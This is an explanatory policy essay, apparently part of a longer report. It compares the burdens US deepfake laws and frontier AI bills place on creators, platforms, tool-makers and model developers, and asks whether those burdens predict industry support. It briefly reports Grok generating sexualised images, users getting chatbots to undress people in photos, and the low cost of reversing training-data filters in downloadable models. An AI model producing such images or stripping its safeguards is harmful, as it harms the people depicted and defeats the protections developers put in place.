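# Who Bears the Burden Under Deepfake Laws and Frontier AI Laws, and Whether It Predicts Industry Support

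## The chain of responsibility and the claim to be tested

A deepfake is an image, video or voice recording that software has generated or altered so that a real person appears to do or say something they never did. Frontier models are the most capable AI models, and laws usually define them by the computing power or money used to train them. Since 2024 American legislators have written laws about both, and the two groups of laws bind different people. Most deepfake laws punish whoever makes or shares a deepfake, and some require the websites that host it to take it down. Frontier AI bills place duties on the companies that build the models, such as testing them, publishing safety plans, or paying for harm their carelessness causes.

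AI companies have backed some of these laws and fought others. One explanation is that a company backs a law when the work and the legal risk fall on someone else. This is fairly hard to test, because a company that would bear the burden of a law may have other reasons to oppose it, some of them good. Judging those reasons requires knowing who could have prevented the harm and what prevention would have cost.

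### One fake nude image

Suppose a man saves a photo of a colleague from her Instagram page, runs it through an app that returns a picture of her naked, and posts the result online.

The chain starts with the model developer, the company that trained the image model inside the app. It could have kept sexual images out of the training data, which leaves a model bad at drawing naked bodies. Stability AI, which publishes its Stable Diffusion models for anyone to download, trained version 1, released in August 2022, on barely filtered web images. For version 2, three months later, it removed adult content first. *Video Deepfake Abuse* (Kamachee, Casper and colleagues, 2025) reports that three sexual search terms on Civitai, the main site where people share modified image models, returned more than 179,000 hits for version 1 and 128 for version 2. Kamachee and colleagues acknowledge that other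 differences between the versions may explain part of that gap, but they probably don't explain most of it. Users complained that version 2 was censored, and this seems to have been the main drawback of removing the images. The next big release, in July 2023, returned over 300,000 hits, and Kamachee and colleagues infer that Stability AI had gone back to training on sexual images.

A developer can also keep the model on its own servers and let people reach it only through a website or programming interface. OpenAI did this with DALL-E 2 in 2022, blocking explicit requests and suspending suspicious accounts, and Kamachee and colleagues know of no large-scale use of that model to make nudes of particular people. This control only helps if the company uses it. xAI also kept Grok on its own servers, but in late December 2025 Grok's image editor was producing up to 7,751 sexualised images an hour.

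The tool-maker, which runs the app, is next in the chain. It sees both the photo and the request, so it can refuse. A general-purpose chatbot loses little by refusing, perhaps annoying some users whose requests were innocent, but a nudification app would lose its whole business. *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole* (Ding, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) cites a count of 55 such apps in Google's store and 47 in Apple's, with $117 million in combined revenue.

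The creator of a deepfake and its distributor, who are often the same person, could simply not make or share it, which would take no money or effort. The hosting platform usually learns of the image only after it is posted. It can then remove the image, as the federal TAKE IT DOWN Act now requires within 48 hours of a report. This takes staff time and leads to some mistaken removals, and it does nothing about the people who have already seen or saved the picture.

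Many other companies are involved in the chain. Ding and colleagues sort the technologies into eleven categories, including search engines, app stores and payment processors. Amazon and Cloudflare provided hosting or content delivery for 62 of the 85 nudification websites in one audit. Mr.DeepFakes, a site with over 650,000 users, shut down in May 2025 because a service provider had cut it off. One company can also fill several roles. Grok posted its images directly in replies on X, so Elon Musk's companies were model developer, tool-maker and platform at once.

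### A weapon, with no platform in between

Suppose someone asks a frontier model for help making a dangerous virus. The chain runs from the model developer, sometimes through another company that built a product on the model, to the user, and then to whoever sells the user materials. Nobody posts anything, so there is no platform to notify. A duty that begins when someone reports the harm would begin after people had fallen ill.

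That pushes prevention back towards the developer, which can filter the training data. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) reports that removing text on dual-use biology (knowledge that serves both medicine and weapons) left a language model's general abilities intact. The developer can also run a second program that screens conversations. Anthropic's *Next generation constitutional classifiers* reports that the company's first version required 23.7% more computing and led to 0.38% more refusals of harmless requests. According to *Constitutional Classifiers++*, a later design needs a fortieth of the computing of a baseline classifier and refuses 0.05% of ordinary traffic.

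If the developer publishes the model for download, users can switch that screening off. Filtering the training data is harder to undo. According to *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026), reversing such a filter in a language model takes far more retraining than removing safeguards added later, but would still cost less than $100. The decision whether to release a downloadable model may therefore be the developer's last good chance to prevent harm.

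Companies that sell synthetic DNA are the other useful checkpoint, because they can screen customers and orders. ARI's *Competitive Compliance* (2026) reports an expert estimate that 20% of orders go unscreened. A bill before the U.S. Congress, S. 3741, would make screening compulsory, and since November 2026 a White House policy has required recipients of federal life-science funding to buy only from certified suppliers, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Issues*.

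In June 2026, leaders from Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft backed DNA screening (WinBuzzer, *AI Leaders From Google, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft Back DNA Screening*, 2026). The duty would fall on DNA suppliers, so the AI companies gave up very little by supporting it. People who sincerely feared engineered pandemics would support it too, and most evidence about industry positions is ambiguous in this way. The Congressional Research Service notes that a group calling for mandatory screening included some members of the gene-synthesis industry's own consortium. Those companies were asking for a burden on themselves, although a company that already screens gives up little when the law makes its cheaper rivals screen too.

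### Standards of fault

Laws differ in whom they bind and in what a victim or prosecutor has to prove. The four common standards run from easiest to hardest on the defendant.

- Intent: the defendant meant to bring about the harm. Miotti and Wasil (2024), in *Combatting deepfakes*, point out how easily a tool-maker can escape this one. A British bill of 2023 covered people who supplied equipment with the intention of enabling fake intimate images, and an app's owner could answer that the app was for consensual edits.
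- Knowledge: the defendant knew about the harm and carried on. Notice and takedown works roughly this way, because a report gives the platform knowledge.
- Reasonable care: the defendant took fewer precautions than a sensible person would have. Falling short is negligence.
- Strict liability: the defendant caused the harm, and nobody has to show carelessness or knowledge.

Judge Learned Hand expressed reasonable care as a formula in 1947. An injurer is negligent for omitting a precaution if B < PL, where B is the burden of the precaution, P is the probability of the accident and L is the size of the loss. Suppose a safeguard costs $1 million and would remove a 2% chance of a $100 million loss. PL is $2 million, so omitting the safeguard is negligent. If the safeguard cost $3 million, omitting it would not be negligent.

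In the simplest case, strict liability produces no more caution than negligence. Schäfer and Schönenberger (1998), in an encyclopedia chapter comparing the two rules, write society's goal as minimising c(x) + d(x), where x is the amount of care the injurer takes, c(x) is the cost of that care, and d(x) is the expected harm at that level of care. Under strict liability the injurer pays both, so it chooses the x that minimises the total. Under negligence, if a court sets the required care at that same x, the injurer chooses it too, because meeting the standard is cheaper than paying for the harm.

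Negligence and strict liability can lead to different decisions about whether to do a risky activity at all. In Schäfer and Schönenberger's example, an activity is worth 100 to the injurer, proper care costs 80, and harm of 30 happens anyway, so society loses 10. Under negligence, a careful injurer owes nothing for the harm, so it goes ahead and gains 20. Under strict liability, it would lose 10 by going ahead, so it would stop. Similarly, negligence leads a developer deciding whether to publish a powerful model for download to consider whether it took reasonable precautions, while strict liability leads it to consider whether publishing is worth the losses to everyone.

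But strict liability has a weakness too. An injurer who is anonymous, or who causes more damage than they can pay for, expects to pay only part of the cost and so takes too little care. People who make deepfakes are often anonymous, and a pandemic would cost more than any AI company could pay. This is one argument for requiring measures such as testing or audits before any harm occurs, instead of relying on lawsuits afterwards.

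### The cheapest cost avoider

In 1970 the legal scholar Guido Calabresi gave a reason for holding one link in the chain responsible rather than another. If people could bargain freely in advance, they would pay whoever could prevent an accident most cheaply to prevent it. Strangers can't bargain in advance, so the courts should put the loss on the party who could have avoided it at the lowest cost, whether that is the injurer, the victim or someone else. This party is called the cheapest cost avoider. Schäfer and Schönenberger limit the idea to accidents that any one of several parties could have prevented alone.

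The person best placed to prevent a fake nude is plainly the man who made it, since he could simply have chosen not to. But the threat of liability only works on people courts can find, and often they can't find him. Among the companies, the tool-maker looks like the next best candidate for liability, because it sees each request and can refuse it. The developer of a downloadable model can't see how people use it after release, so it can have a respectable economic argument for opposing liability for deepfakes.

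For weapons, the same argument supports placing more responsibility on developers. *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024) reviews economic studies and reports that AI developers tend to be the least-cost avoiders, increasingly so as models become more autonomous and as developers know more than the operators who use them. A company that invokes Calabresi against a deepfake bill should, to be consistent, accept considerable responsibility under a frontier bill.

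*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) argues that it is a mistake to search for a single cheapest link where several parties can each reduce the harm, because exempting any of them from liability encourages that party to under-invest in safety. The cheapest link may also be hard to identify, since no one in the chain sees the whole system. As *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) notes, users know best how they will use a model but may not know the failure modes that people further up the chain have found. *Governing AI Agents* (2025) suggests asking both who could have prevented the harm and who can afford to repair it afterwards, which tends to favour suing large companies. In *The Costs of The Costs of Accidents* (2005), the philosopher Jules Coleman makes a more fundamental objection, that Calabresi changed the subject by treating accidents as a problem of costs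 when the law of injuries could just as plausibly be about wrongs. On that view, the man who made the picture owes his colleague something even if Stability AI could have prevented the harm for less.

### Placement is a choice

A legislature need not regulate only one link in the chain. Miotti and Wasil, writing for the campaign group Control AI, proposed binding nearly all of them. They argue that only a handful of companies build capable image models, while billions of people could use one, and that nobody can recall software once people have downloaded it. They would make creating and sharing deepfakes a crime and let victims sue. Model developers would be liable for negligence unless they kept illegal material out of the training data and built in safeguards against deepfake pornography and fraud that users could not easily remove. Companies that offer models or rent out computing power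 would have to watch for abusive users, much as banks watch for money laundering.

The proposed duty comes close to a ban on publishing downloadable image models, because no known safeguard on such a model is very hard to remove. Miotti and Wasil seem to accept this, as they expect that malicious users would be left with only services that a company controls.

*From Incidents to Insights* (Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025) analysed all 962 incidents in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of press reports about AI failures, along with 4,743 related reports. It sorted the incidents by whether the reports identified the developer and the deployer (whoever put the system to use). Neither was known in 9.4% of incidents (about 90), and 80% of those (about 72) involved deepfakes. The database relies on English-language news and a few busy volunteers, so the true rate may be far from 9.4%.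 A court might also have identified companies that journalists did not. Still, a victim who can't tell which tool made an image will struggle to sue the tool's maker. Richards and colleagues add that incidents in which neither party is identified seem to provoke the strongest demands for new laws. Legislators may therefore hear most about deepfakes from cases with no obvious company to blame.

Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt (2025), in *Deepfakes on Demand*, studied the supply of tools. They collected all 34,439 models tagged "Celebrity" on Civitai, which had about 14.9 million downloads. Most were small add-on files that teach an existing model one person's face. They also hand-labelled 15,349 variants of two popular model families, Stable Diffusion and Flux, on Civitai and Hugging Face. Of these, 2,083 imitated identifiable people, 96% of them women. From the sites' rules and some tutorials,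 they concluded that about 20 photos, 15 minutes and a good consumer graphics card are enough to make another such model. They generated no images, so the figures are for tools, not fake nudes, and only 14.5% of the "Celebrity" models were tagged "sexy".

Many people stand between the developer and the victim. Hawkins and colleagues counted 2,804 accounts that had uploaded "Celebrity" models, including one that had uploaded 975. A court would have to decide how far Stability AI is responsible for what these people do. Hawkins and colleagues would start with the hosting sites, which could enforce their own rules and ban repeat uploaders. But when Civitai banned models of real people in May 2025, after new regulations and pressure from payment companies, users saved over 5,000 of these models and moved them to Hugging Face.

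State legislatures differ on which technology companies to cover, if any. Ding and colleagues read 63 state laws on fake intimate images and found that five (7.9%) explicitly mention technology companies. The California and New York laws concern platforms. Tennessee's law covers software designed to make such images, while Arkansas's covers image generators that lacked reasonable safeguards and that someone has used to make them. A nudification app that nobody has used yet could therefore violate Tennessee's law but not Arkansas's. Texas's law mentions AI developers to specify when its offence does not apply to them. Minnesota has since passed a law covering whoever owns or controls a nudification service.

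Laws in other fields also differ in whom they hold responsible. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026) describes a 2026 Colorado law on automated decisions that divides responsibility in discrimination cases between developers and deployers according to each one's fault. The European Union spreads duties along the supply chain and extends strict liability to makers of defective software, according to *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026).

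### The claim and its rivals

The claim to be tested is that the more heavily a bill burdens an AI company, the more likely the company is to oppose it, and that the company's stated beliefs about the risk add little to the prediction.

Burden means what a law costs a given company, judged by five features:

1. Whom the law binds. A law that binds only creators costs a model developer nothing directly.
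2. The standard of fault, from intent (light) to strict liability (heavy).
3. The work required before any harm. An annual audit costs money even if nothing ever goes wrong.
4. The maximum penalty.
5. Who can sue. An attorney general will pick a few cases, but a private right of action lets every injured person sue.

All five features come from the text of the law, so anyone can record them before looking up who supported the bill. Looking up support first would make the claim circular, because any law that companies complained about would count as heavy. The features don't add up to a single score, and a law can be heavy on one and light on another. Burden also varies by company. A takedown rule creates a lot of work for a social network but doesn't affect a company that doesn't run one.

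At least five other explanations could produce similar behaviour. Companies may act on their beliefs about the risk. They may back laws that require what they already do. In Harvard Gazette's *How AI deepfakes have skirted revenge porn laws*, the law professor Rebecca Tushnet said in January 2026 that none of the other big models allowed what Grok did. A ban on nudification should therefore require little change from most of Grok's rivals, though Ding and colleagues cite reporting that users had got ChatGPT and Gemini to strip women in photos down to bikinis. Companies may also fear being seen to oppose victims. Teenagers have spoken publicly about fake nudes of themselves, whereas the victims of an AI-assisted weapon are so far hypothetical. Companies may be acting on free-speech principles. Tushnet notes that sexual mockery, including pornography about Marie Antoinette, has long been a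 form of political speech. A large company may also welcome a rule that it can afford and its smaller competitors can't.

The grid below shows the position each explanation predicts an AI developer will take on deepfake laws and frontier AI laws, depending on whether the burden on developers is light or heavy.

| Explanation | Deepfake law, light | Deepfake law, heavy | Frontier law, light | Frontier law, heavy |
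|---|---|---|---|---|
| Burden | Support or no objection | Oppose | Support or no objection | Oppose |
| Beliefs about risk | Support | Support | Support from companies that warn of catastrophe | Support from the same companies, perhaps stronger |
| Existing compliance | Support | Support if its models already refuse | Support if it already publishes safety plans | Oppose, unless it already does the work |
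| Cost of opposing victims | Support | Silence, or quiet lobbying | No effect | Open opposition is cheap |
| Free-speech principle | Oppose if lawful speech would come down too | Oppose, more strongly | No view, unless the law compels statements | Mostly no view |
| Cost to competitors | Support if rivals run platforms | Support if rivals would pay more | Large companies mildly in favour | Large companies in favour, small ones opposed |

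Nearly every row allows for support in the two light columns, so a company's backing for a takedown law is weak evidence of its motives. The heavy columns are more informative. If a developer whose models already refuse to undress people still fights a law that would bind it, that is evidence that burden, rather than existing compliance, explains its position. If a company that warns of catastrophe opposes a strict frontier bill, that is evidence against beliefs about risk as the explanation, unless the company can show that the bill would not have reduced the risk. The best comparison is one company facing two laws about the same danger, one heavy and one light. Its beliefs about the danger should be about the same in both cases, so a change of position needs another explanation.

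A company's silence on a bill is the hardest position to classify. The company may not care about the bill, or its trade association may already be lobbying against it on the company's behalf. For deepfake laws that place a heavy burden on companies, trade associations' letters may be better evidence than the companies' own statements, because publicly opposing victims hurts a company's reputation.

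## The TAKE IT DOWN Act: crimes for publishers, removal duties for platforms

Until 2025, Americans whose intimate pictures had spread online without their consent had to rely mostly on state law. Every state now has a law against sharing such pictures, though not all of these laws cover fakes. They apply mainly to the person who shared the picture, and few of those that cover fakes mention technology companies. States have little room to go further, because Section 230, a federal law from 1996, generally stops them from holding a website liable for what its users post.

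The *TAKE IT DOWN Act* passed the Senate unanimously in February 2025 and the House in April by 409 votes to 2, and President Trump signed it on May 19. Its criminal ban on publishing intimate images without consent took effect immediately. Platforms' duty to remove those images began a year later, on May 19, 2026.

### The crime

The Act makes it a crime to use an online service to "knowingly publish" an intimate image of an identifiable person without their consent. It does not criminalise making or keeping the image. The man who ran his colleague's photo through a nudification app would have broken this law only when he posted the result.

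If the image is a fake of an adult, the prosecutor must also prove that:

- the person did not consent to its publication;
- the person had not voluntarily exposed what it shows in a public or commercial setting;
- what it shows is not a matter of public concern; and
- the publisher meant to cause harm, or the publication did cause harm, whether psychological, financial or reputational.

The test for real images of adults is nearly the same, except that the first point is whether the person shown could reasonably expect privacy when someone took or obtained the picture. For images of children, the prosecutor must instead show that the publisher wanted to abuse, humiliate, harass or degrade the child, or to arouse or gratify someone's sexual desire. Agreeing to be photographed doesn't count as agreeing to publication.

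A fake counts as a "digital forgery" only if a reasonable person, looking at the whole image, could not tell it from a real one. Cartoons fall outside this definition, and a picture with a large "AI-generated" label across it arguably does too. The image must also be intimate, which roughly means that it shows nudity or a sexual act. Feiner (2026) points out in *America's dangerous, messy deepfakes crackdown is here* that some of the pictures Grok made of undressed women may not have been explicit enough to qualify.

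The maximum sentence is two years in prison for an image of an adult and three for an image of a child. Threatening to publish a fake carries up to 18 months, or 30 months if it shows a child. Courts must also order offenders to pay restitution and to give up the proceeds and any equipment they used.

### The removal duty

The Act's second part covers any website, app or online service that is open to the public and is mainly a forum for user posts. It also covers any service that regularly publishes nonconsensual intimate images as part of its business, whoever supplies them. The Act exempts internet providers, email, and sites such as news outlets where comments are incidental to material the site chose itself. ZwillGen's *Nonconsensual Intimate Imagery on Your Platform?* (2025), a law firm's guide, notes that the Act does not exempt small companies, non-profits or services with end-to-end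 encryption.

Each covered platform must set up a way for people to report images of themselves and must explain it in plain language. The person in the picture, or someone they have authorised, then sends a written notice containing:

1. a signature, on paper or electronic;
2. enough information for the platform to find the image;
3. a short statement that the person believes in good faith that the image is not consensual, with any relevant details; and
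4. contact details.

A platform has 48 hours after receiving a valid notice to remove the image and make reasonable efforts to find and remove "known identical copies". The requirement doesn't seem to cover altered copies, so a second notice might be necessary if someone crops the picture and posts it again. The notice doesn't need to address harm or public concern, so the removal duty reaches some images whose publication would not be a crime.

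A platform is not liable for removing a lawful image if it acted in good faith because the circumstances made the image look unlawful. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces the removal duties, and a platform that fails to "reasonably comply" with them faces a penalty of up to $53,088 per violation. Nothing in the Act lets a victim or a state attorney general sue a platform that ignores a notice.

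Platforms need more than a web form to meet the 48-hour deadline. WilmerHale's *The TAKE IT DOWN Act Goes Live* (2026), written for the law firm's clients, advises platforms to staff a process that can run continually, keep records of every report, and use image matching to catch reposts. FTC Chairman Andrew Ferguson has asked for more than the Act requires. According to Mondaq's *May 19 Deadline For TAKE IT DOWN Act Compliance*, his letters told platforms to give each request a number and to explain any refusal to remove an image. He also asked them to consider storing a hash of each removed image, a digital fingerprint that lets software recognise the same file again, and sharing these hashes with other organisations.

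### What it asks of a company that only builds models

The Act places almost no burden on a company that trains an image model but doesn't host what people make with it. Such a company isn't a covered platform because it has no forum for user posts. It has no duty to filter its training data, refuse requests or test its model, and it doesn't commit the offence when a customer publishes a fake.

But if a developer added a public feed where users posted their creations, that feed would probably be a covered platform. Feiner writes that it is unclear whether the owners of a tool like Grok, which posted its own output on X, could be criminally liable as creators. It is also unclear whether the removal duty applies to images that a chatbot shows only to the user who asked for them.

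The FTC has already applied the removal duty to one group of tool-makers. On May 20, 2026, it sent warning letters to 12 companies that offer nudification tools, telling them they appeared to be violating the Act because victims had no way to request removal of images on their sites. The FTC was treating the sites as hosts, and the violation it identified was the lack of a reporting process. A nudification site could apparently fix that by adding a form and honouring requests, while continuing to undress people in photos, most of whom would never know there was anything to report.

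### Enforcement so far

Prosecutors have used the criminal part several times. The first person convicted, James Strahler of Columbus, Ohio, pleaded guilty in April 2026 to harassing several victims with real and AI-generated sexual images. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Columbus man pleads guilty to cyberstalking exes, creating AI-generated obscene material* reports that he had more than 24 AI platforms and more than 100 web-based models installed on his phone. The Act did not require the companies behind those tools to stop him. 404 Media's *First 'Take It Down Act' Sentencing Puts Man Behind Bars* reported that a court sentenced Strahler to 15 years in September. He had also created and posted child sexual abuse images and threatened his victims with violence, so most of that term presumably reflects his other crimes.

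In June 2026 federal agents seized CFAKE.com and SOCFAKE.com, which carried hundreds of thousands of sexual deepfakes of famous women. The U.S. Department of Justice's *United States Seizes Domain Names Publishing Nude Digital Forgeries of Famous Women* calls this the first seizure of a domain under the Act. French police arrested a suspect in Nice. To issue the warrant, a judge had to find probable cause that the domains were being used to commit the new offence. The seizure is an early sign that the Act's criminal part can reach a whole website as well as the people who post on it.

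Enforcement against ordinary platforms has been much quieter. The FTC (2026) wrote to 15 large companies in the week before the deadline and opened a complaints website on deadline day. In late September, the FTC's *How to report a platform that doesn't take down your intimate images* (2026) was still inviting victims to use the site. The FTC does not seem to have sued any platform under the Act yet. Its October 2026 case against Digital Forensics, which offered help to sextortion victims, was about misleading advertising.

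Indicator, a publication that covers online deception, checked 16 apps and platforms between May 12 and May 19 and found a way to report fake nudes on all of them except Apple's App Store (*Tech platforms are now required by US law to remove deepfake nudes*). Bluesky accepted reports only from logged-in users, although many victims don't have an account on the site where their picture appears. Indicator didn't test whether the platforms removed anything within 48 hours.

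### The companies that backed it

Many technology companies supported the bill, some before either chamber had voted on it. In the summer of 2024, the Senate Commerce Committee's *Broad Coalition Urges Swift Passage of Sen. Cruz's TAKE IT DOWN Act* listed Microsoft, Meta, TikTok, Bumble, Match Group and IBM as supporters, along with the trade groups TechNet and Internet Works and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce. *The TAKE IT DOWN Act List of Supporting Organizations*, also from the committee, later added Google, Adobe, Roblox and the Entertainment Software Association. Amazon, X and Hive, which sells software for detecting harmful images, signed a letter to House leaders in April 2025. Snap, which owns Snapchat, also backed the bill.

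Other business groups joined them. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Coalition Letter on S. 146* (2025) lists BSA, the Business Roundtable, the HR Policy Association, the Information Technology Industry Council and the Software & Information Industry Association (SIIA). The 90 names on the committee's list include Encode Justice and Americans for Responsible Innovation, which also campaign for rules on frontier AI, but not OpenAI or Anthropic.

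In a letter to House leaders quoted in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Momentum Builds for TAKE IT DOWN Act*, technology companies blamed the harm on "bad actors" who are "tireless in their attempts to misuse and exploit" AI, and predicted that the law would "better equip tech companies to take action". The published passages do not mention that the law would fine the companies for failing to act. A letter from more than 185 organisations, led by the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, was more direct, calling on Congress to "hold technology companies accountable". X and Adobe signed that letter too, according to MLex's *X and Adobe join effort to pass Take It Down Act* (2025).

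The U.S. Chamber's own letter, *C TEC Take It Down Support* (Crenshaw, 2025), has a similar gap. It praised the bill for making it a crime to distribute deepfakes but didn't discuss the removal duty.

### Why the platforms accepted a cost

At least nine of the 15 companies that received the FTC's letters had endorsed the Act even though it binds them: Google's parent Alphabet, Amazon, Bumble, Match Group, Meta, Microsoft, Snap, TikTok and X. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *TAKE IT DOWN Act Coalition Letter* (2025) cited this support from "the very companies that it would cover" as a reason to pass the bill.

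The burden was fairly small, though, and some companies were already doing most of what the law required. Meta's head of women's safety, Cindy Southworth, told Indicator that the company had "already been compliant for several months" when the deadline arrived. Meta had helped develop StopNCII.org, a service that lets victims create hashes of their images so that participating platforms can block them. Snap said the law fitted with work it was already doing.

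This explanation works less well for X. According to Indicator, researchers who reported deepfake nudes to X in 2024 found that it failed to remove them. X had to build new reporting tools for the deadline, and The Dallas Express' *Take It Down Act Enforced* reports that X said it had invested in automation and outside partners. So X endorsed a law that probably required it to change its practices.

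The removal duty's design kept costs down for everyone. A platform doesn't have to search for intimate images until someone reports one, and it doesn't have to submit to audits or publish safety plans. The number of requests is hard to predict, but each concerns a specific image that the victim has already found.

The limits on who can sue may matter even more. Suppose a platform mishandled 1,000 valid notices. If the FTC counted each as one violation, the maximum penalty would be about $53 million, which a company like Google could easily pay. But the FTC would first have to notice the problem, decide to sue, and show that the platform's efforts were unreasonable. If victims could sue, the platform might face 1,000 separate cases, and lawyers might look for more.

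The companies may also have expected the FTC to leave them alone. Mary Anne Franks, president of the Cyber Civil Rights Initiative, which campaigns against image-based abuse, told Feiner she was "suspicious" of the platforms' support because they usually attack new rules as a burden on free speech. She fears that they "know it's never actually going to be used against them". Linda Yaccarino, then X's chief executive, attended the signing ceremony, and X's owner, Elon Musk, was working for the administration at the time. Franks has no direct evidence of what the companies expected, but if she is right, the Act burdens companies on good terms with the government less than its text implies.

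The timing of the endorsements also affects how much we can infer from them. X endorsed the bill after the Senate had passed it unanimously, when opposing it would have achieved little and looked bad. Meta, Microsoft and TikTok endorsed it in 2024, when they could still have tried to weaken or delay it.

Some supporters helped shape the bill. In 2024 Internet Works, whose members include smaller platforms, thanked the committee for making it a "constructive partner" and said that an amended version would make compliance easier for small and medium-sized companies. This complicates the claim that light burdens win industry support, because legislators may have made the burden light to win that support. In that case, light burdens and industry support would go together even if companies also cared about other things.

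### The case against it

Many opponents of the removal duty support the criminal offence. In *A Takedown of the Take It Down Act*, Miers (2025) accepts that nonconsensual imagery is a serious harm but calls the Act "a weapon of mass censorship". The Electronic Frontier Foundation, the Cato Institute and Public Knowledge have also warned about its effects on lawful speech.

Their main argument is that platforms have an incentive to remove reported pictures even when the Act probably doesn't cover them. Suppose a moderator thinks there is a 5% chance that a picture is covered. Leaving it up risks a penalty of as much as $53,088, so the expected cost is up to $2,654, or $531 if the chance is only 1%. Taking it down costs the platform almost nothing, because the Act protects good-faith removals. The real expected costs of leaving it up must be far lower, since the FTC will pursue few cases and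 must show that the platform acted unreasonably, but removal is still cheaper. Riana Pfefferkorn, a policy fellow at Stanford, described the result to Indicator as "shoot first, ask questions never".

Copyright law has a similar notice system with two checks on abuse that this Act lacks. The person who posted the material can send a counter-notice to have it restored, and people who knowingly make false claims can be liable for damages. The TAKE IT DOWN Act itself does little to deter someone from signing a false statement to get a lawful picture removed. Pfefferkorn worries most about trans people, sex workers whose images are consensual, and political speech. Trump told Congress in 2025 that he would "use that bill for myself", and Franks fears that the government will go after unpopular sites such as Wikipedia while ignoring the worst offenders.

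Supporters can answer that the law covers a narrow kind of image, which is usually easier to recognise than a libel or a copyright violation. Many large platforms already ban these images even when they are lawful. The good-faith protection may not have changed much, because Section 230 already gave platforms wide freedom to remove content they didn't want. Nobody seems to have published a count of wrongful removals since May 2026, so the size of the problem is unclear.

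Platforms may also face some criminal risk. The offence applies to "any person", which can include a company, and the Act doesn't define "publish". Section 230 doesn't block federal criminal prosecutions. A prosecutor might therefore argue that a platform knowingly publishes an image if it leaves it up after receiving a notice. The Act extends an existing defence to companies that only provide access to networks they don't control, which would protect an internet provider but probably not a site that hosts the image on its own servers.

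There are good arguments against this reading. The offence describes someone who *uses* an online service to publish, which seems to mean the person posting. Congress also wrote a separate civil penalty for platforms that ignore notices, which it would have had little reason to do if ignoring them were already a crime. The seizure of CFAKE.com doesn't settle the question, because a site devoted to sexual deepfakes is very different from Facebook. But the uncertainty gives cautious platforms another reason to remove whatever people report.

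### The DEFIANCE Act

Federal prosecutors and the FTC enforce the TAKE IT DOWN Act, and victims can't sue under it. Since 2022, a federal law has allowed people to sue over real intimate images shared without consent. The DEFIANCE Act would extend that right to sexually explicit deepfakes. According to Semblen's *The DEFIANCE Act (S. 1837)*, a victim could sue anyone who knowingly made the image, shared it, requested and received it, or held it intending to share it. The defendant must have known that the victim didn't consent or recklessly ignored that possibility. Unlike the TAKE IT DOWN Act, the bill would cover images labeled as fake.

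Victims could claim $150,000, or $250,000 if the image was linked to sexual assault, stalking or harassment. They could instead claim their actual losses and the defendant's profits. They would have ten years to sue from the day they discovered the image or turned 18, whichever came later.

The Senate passed the bill by unanimous consent on January 13, 2026, having passed an earlier version in 2024. The House has not voted on it. On November 17, Paris Hilton and the bill's House sponsors, Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez and Laurel Lee, held a news conference at the Capitol to demand a vote. CBS News' *Paris Hilton returns to Capitol to push for House vote* reported that House Speaker Mike Johnson's office didn't respond when asked why the bill had stalled.

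Industry opposition doesn't appear to be the main reason the bill has stalled. Raw Story's *Terrified GOP scuttles 'splashy' bill to stop foe* (2026) relays a report that Republican leaders held it back to deny Ocasio-Cortez a victory before a possible presidential run. Ocasio-Cortez has given the same explanation, according to *AOC Says Bipartisan Bill Against Sexual Predators Is Frozen in Congress* (DeFrank, 2026). Both accounts warrant some caution, since the first relies on unnamed sources and the second comes from the bill's sponsor. The bill's 70 House co-sponsors are split evenly between the parties.

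Several technology companies support the bill. UA.News' *Paris Hilton urges US House to pass deepfake bill*, citing CNBC, lists Microsoft and Snap as supporters and reports that in June 2026 OpenAI became the first AI company to endorse it. SIIA urged the House to pass an earlier version in December 2024. So a private right of action alone doesn't stop companies from supporting a bill. Their support seems to depend on whom the victims could sue, and here the obvious targets are the people who make and share the images.

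Tool-makers still face some risk, because victims might argue that a company whose software produced the picture had "made" it. They would have to prove that the company knew there was no consent or recklessly ignored the possibility, which would be difficult if its model normally refused such requests and easier if it had ignored thousands of complaints. Platforms face less risk, because the exception to Section 230 for federal crimes doesn't cover civil suits like these. Axios' *Tech groups back bills to fight harmful AI imagery* (2024) had predicted that both bills stood a better chance than other online safety bills because "they don't go after tech company behavior or legal shields". That description fits the DEFIANCE Act but understates the TAKE IT DOWN Act's demands on platforms.

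### California's election deepfake law

X supported a federal removal duty for intimate images but sued to block a state removal duty for election deepfakes. California's AB 2655, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2024, applied to platforms with at least a million users in the state. Around elections, these platforms had to let people report deceptive AI-generated or altered content about candidates and election officials, and respond to each report within 36 hours. They had to remove the most harmful content within 72 hours of a report and label other fakes. The law exempted satire and parody.

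X sued in November 2024, arguing that AB 2655 violated both the First Amendment and Section 230. In August 2025 federal judge John Mendez ruled that Section 230 overrode the law, so he didn't need to decide the free-speech question. He also struck down a companion law, AB 2839, on First Amendment grounds. That law was aimed at people who distribute election deepfakes.

AB 2655 was in some ways the lighter of the two laws for X. It gave platforms more time to remove content and carried no fines, although candidates and officials could ask a court to order a platform to comply. But the moderation work was probably harder. A moderator can usually see that a picture shows a naked person, and the notice includes the claim that she didn't consent. It takes much more judgement to decide whether a video of a politician is deceptive, whether it is likely to hurt them, and whether it is a joke, and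 any mistake would draw accusations of bias.

X sued over California's AB 2655 but endorsed the TAKE IT DOWN Act, even though civil liberties groups expected the federal law to lead to the removal of lawful speech. Two practical differences may explain these positions better than a principled commitment to free speech. Fighting the TAKE IT DOWN Act would have meant publicly opposing victims of sexual abuse, while fighting AB 2655 meant opposing politicians who wanted to control what people posted about them. X also had a strong legal defence against California in Section 230, but no comparable defence against Congress.

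## The NO FAKES Act: liability only for tools built to imitate people

The TAKE IT DOWN Act covers only intimate images, so it does not help a singer whose cloned voice appears on a song she never recorded. It also would not have helped Tom Hanks, who, according to UA.News' *CAA CEO urges Congress to pass law against deepfakes*, warned his followers in 2023 about a dental advertisement featuring an AI-generated younger version of him. The NO FAKES Act, a bill now before the Senate as S. 4591, would give everyone a property right in their own voice and appearance and let them sue over realistic imitations. Defendants could include platforms and some tool-makers.

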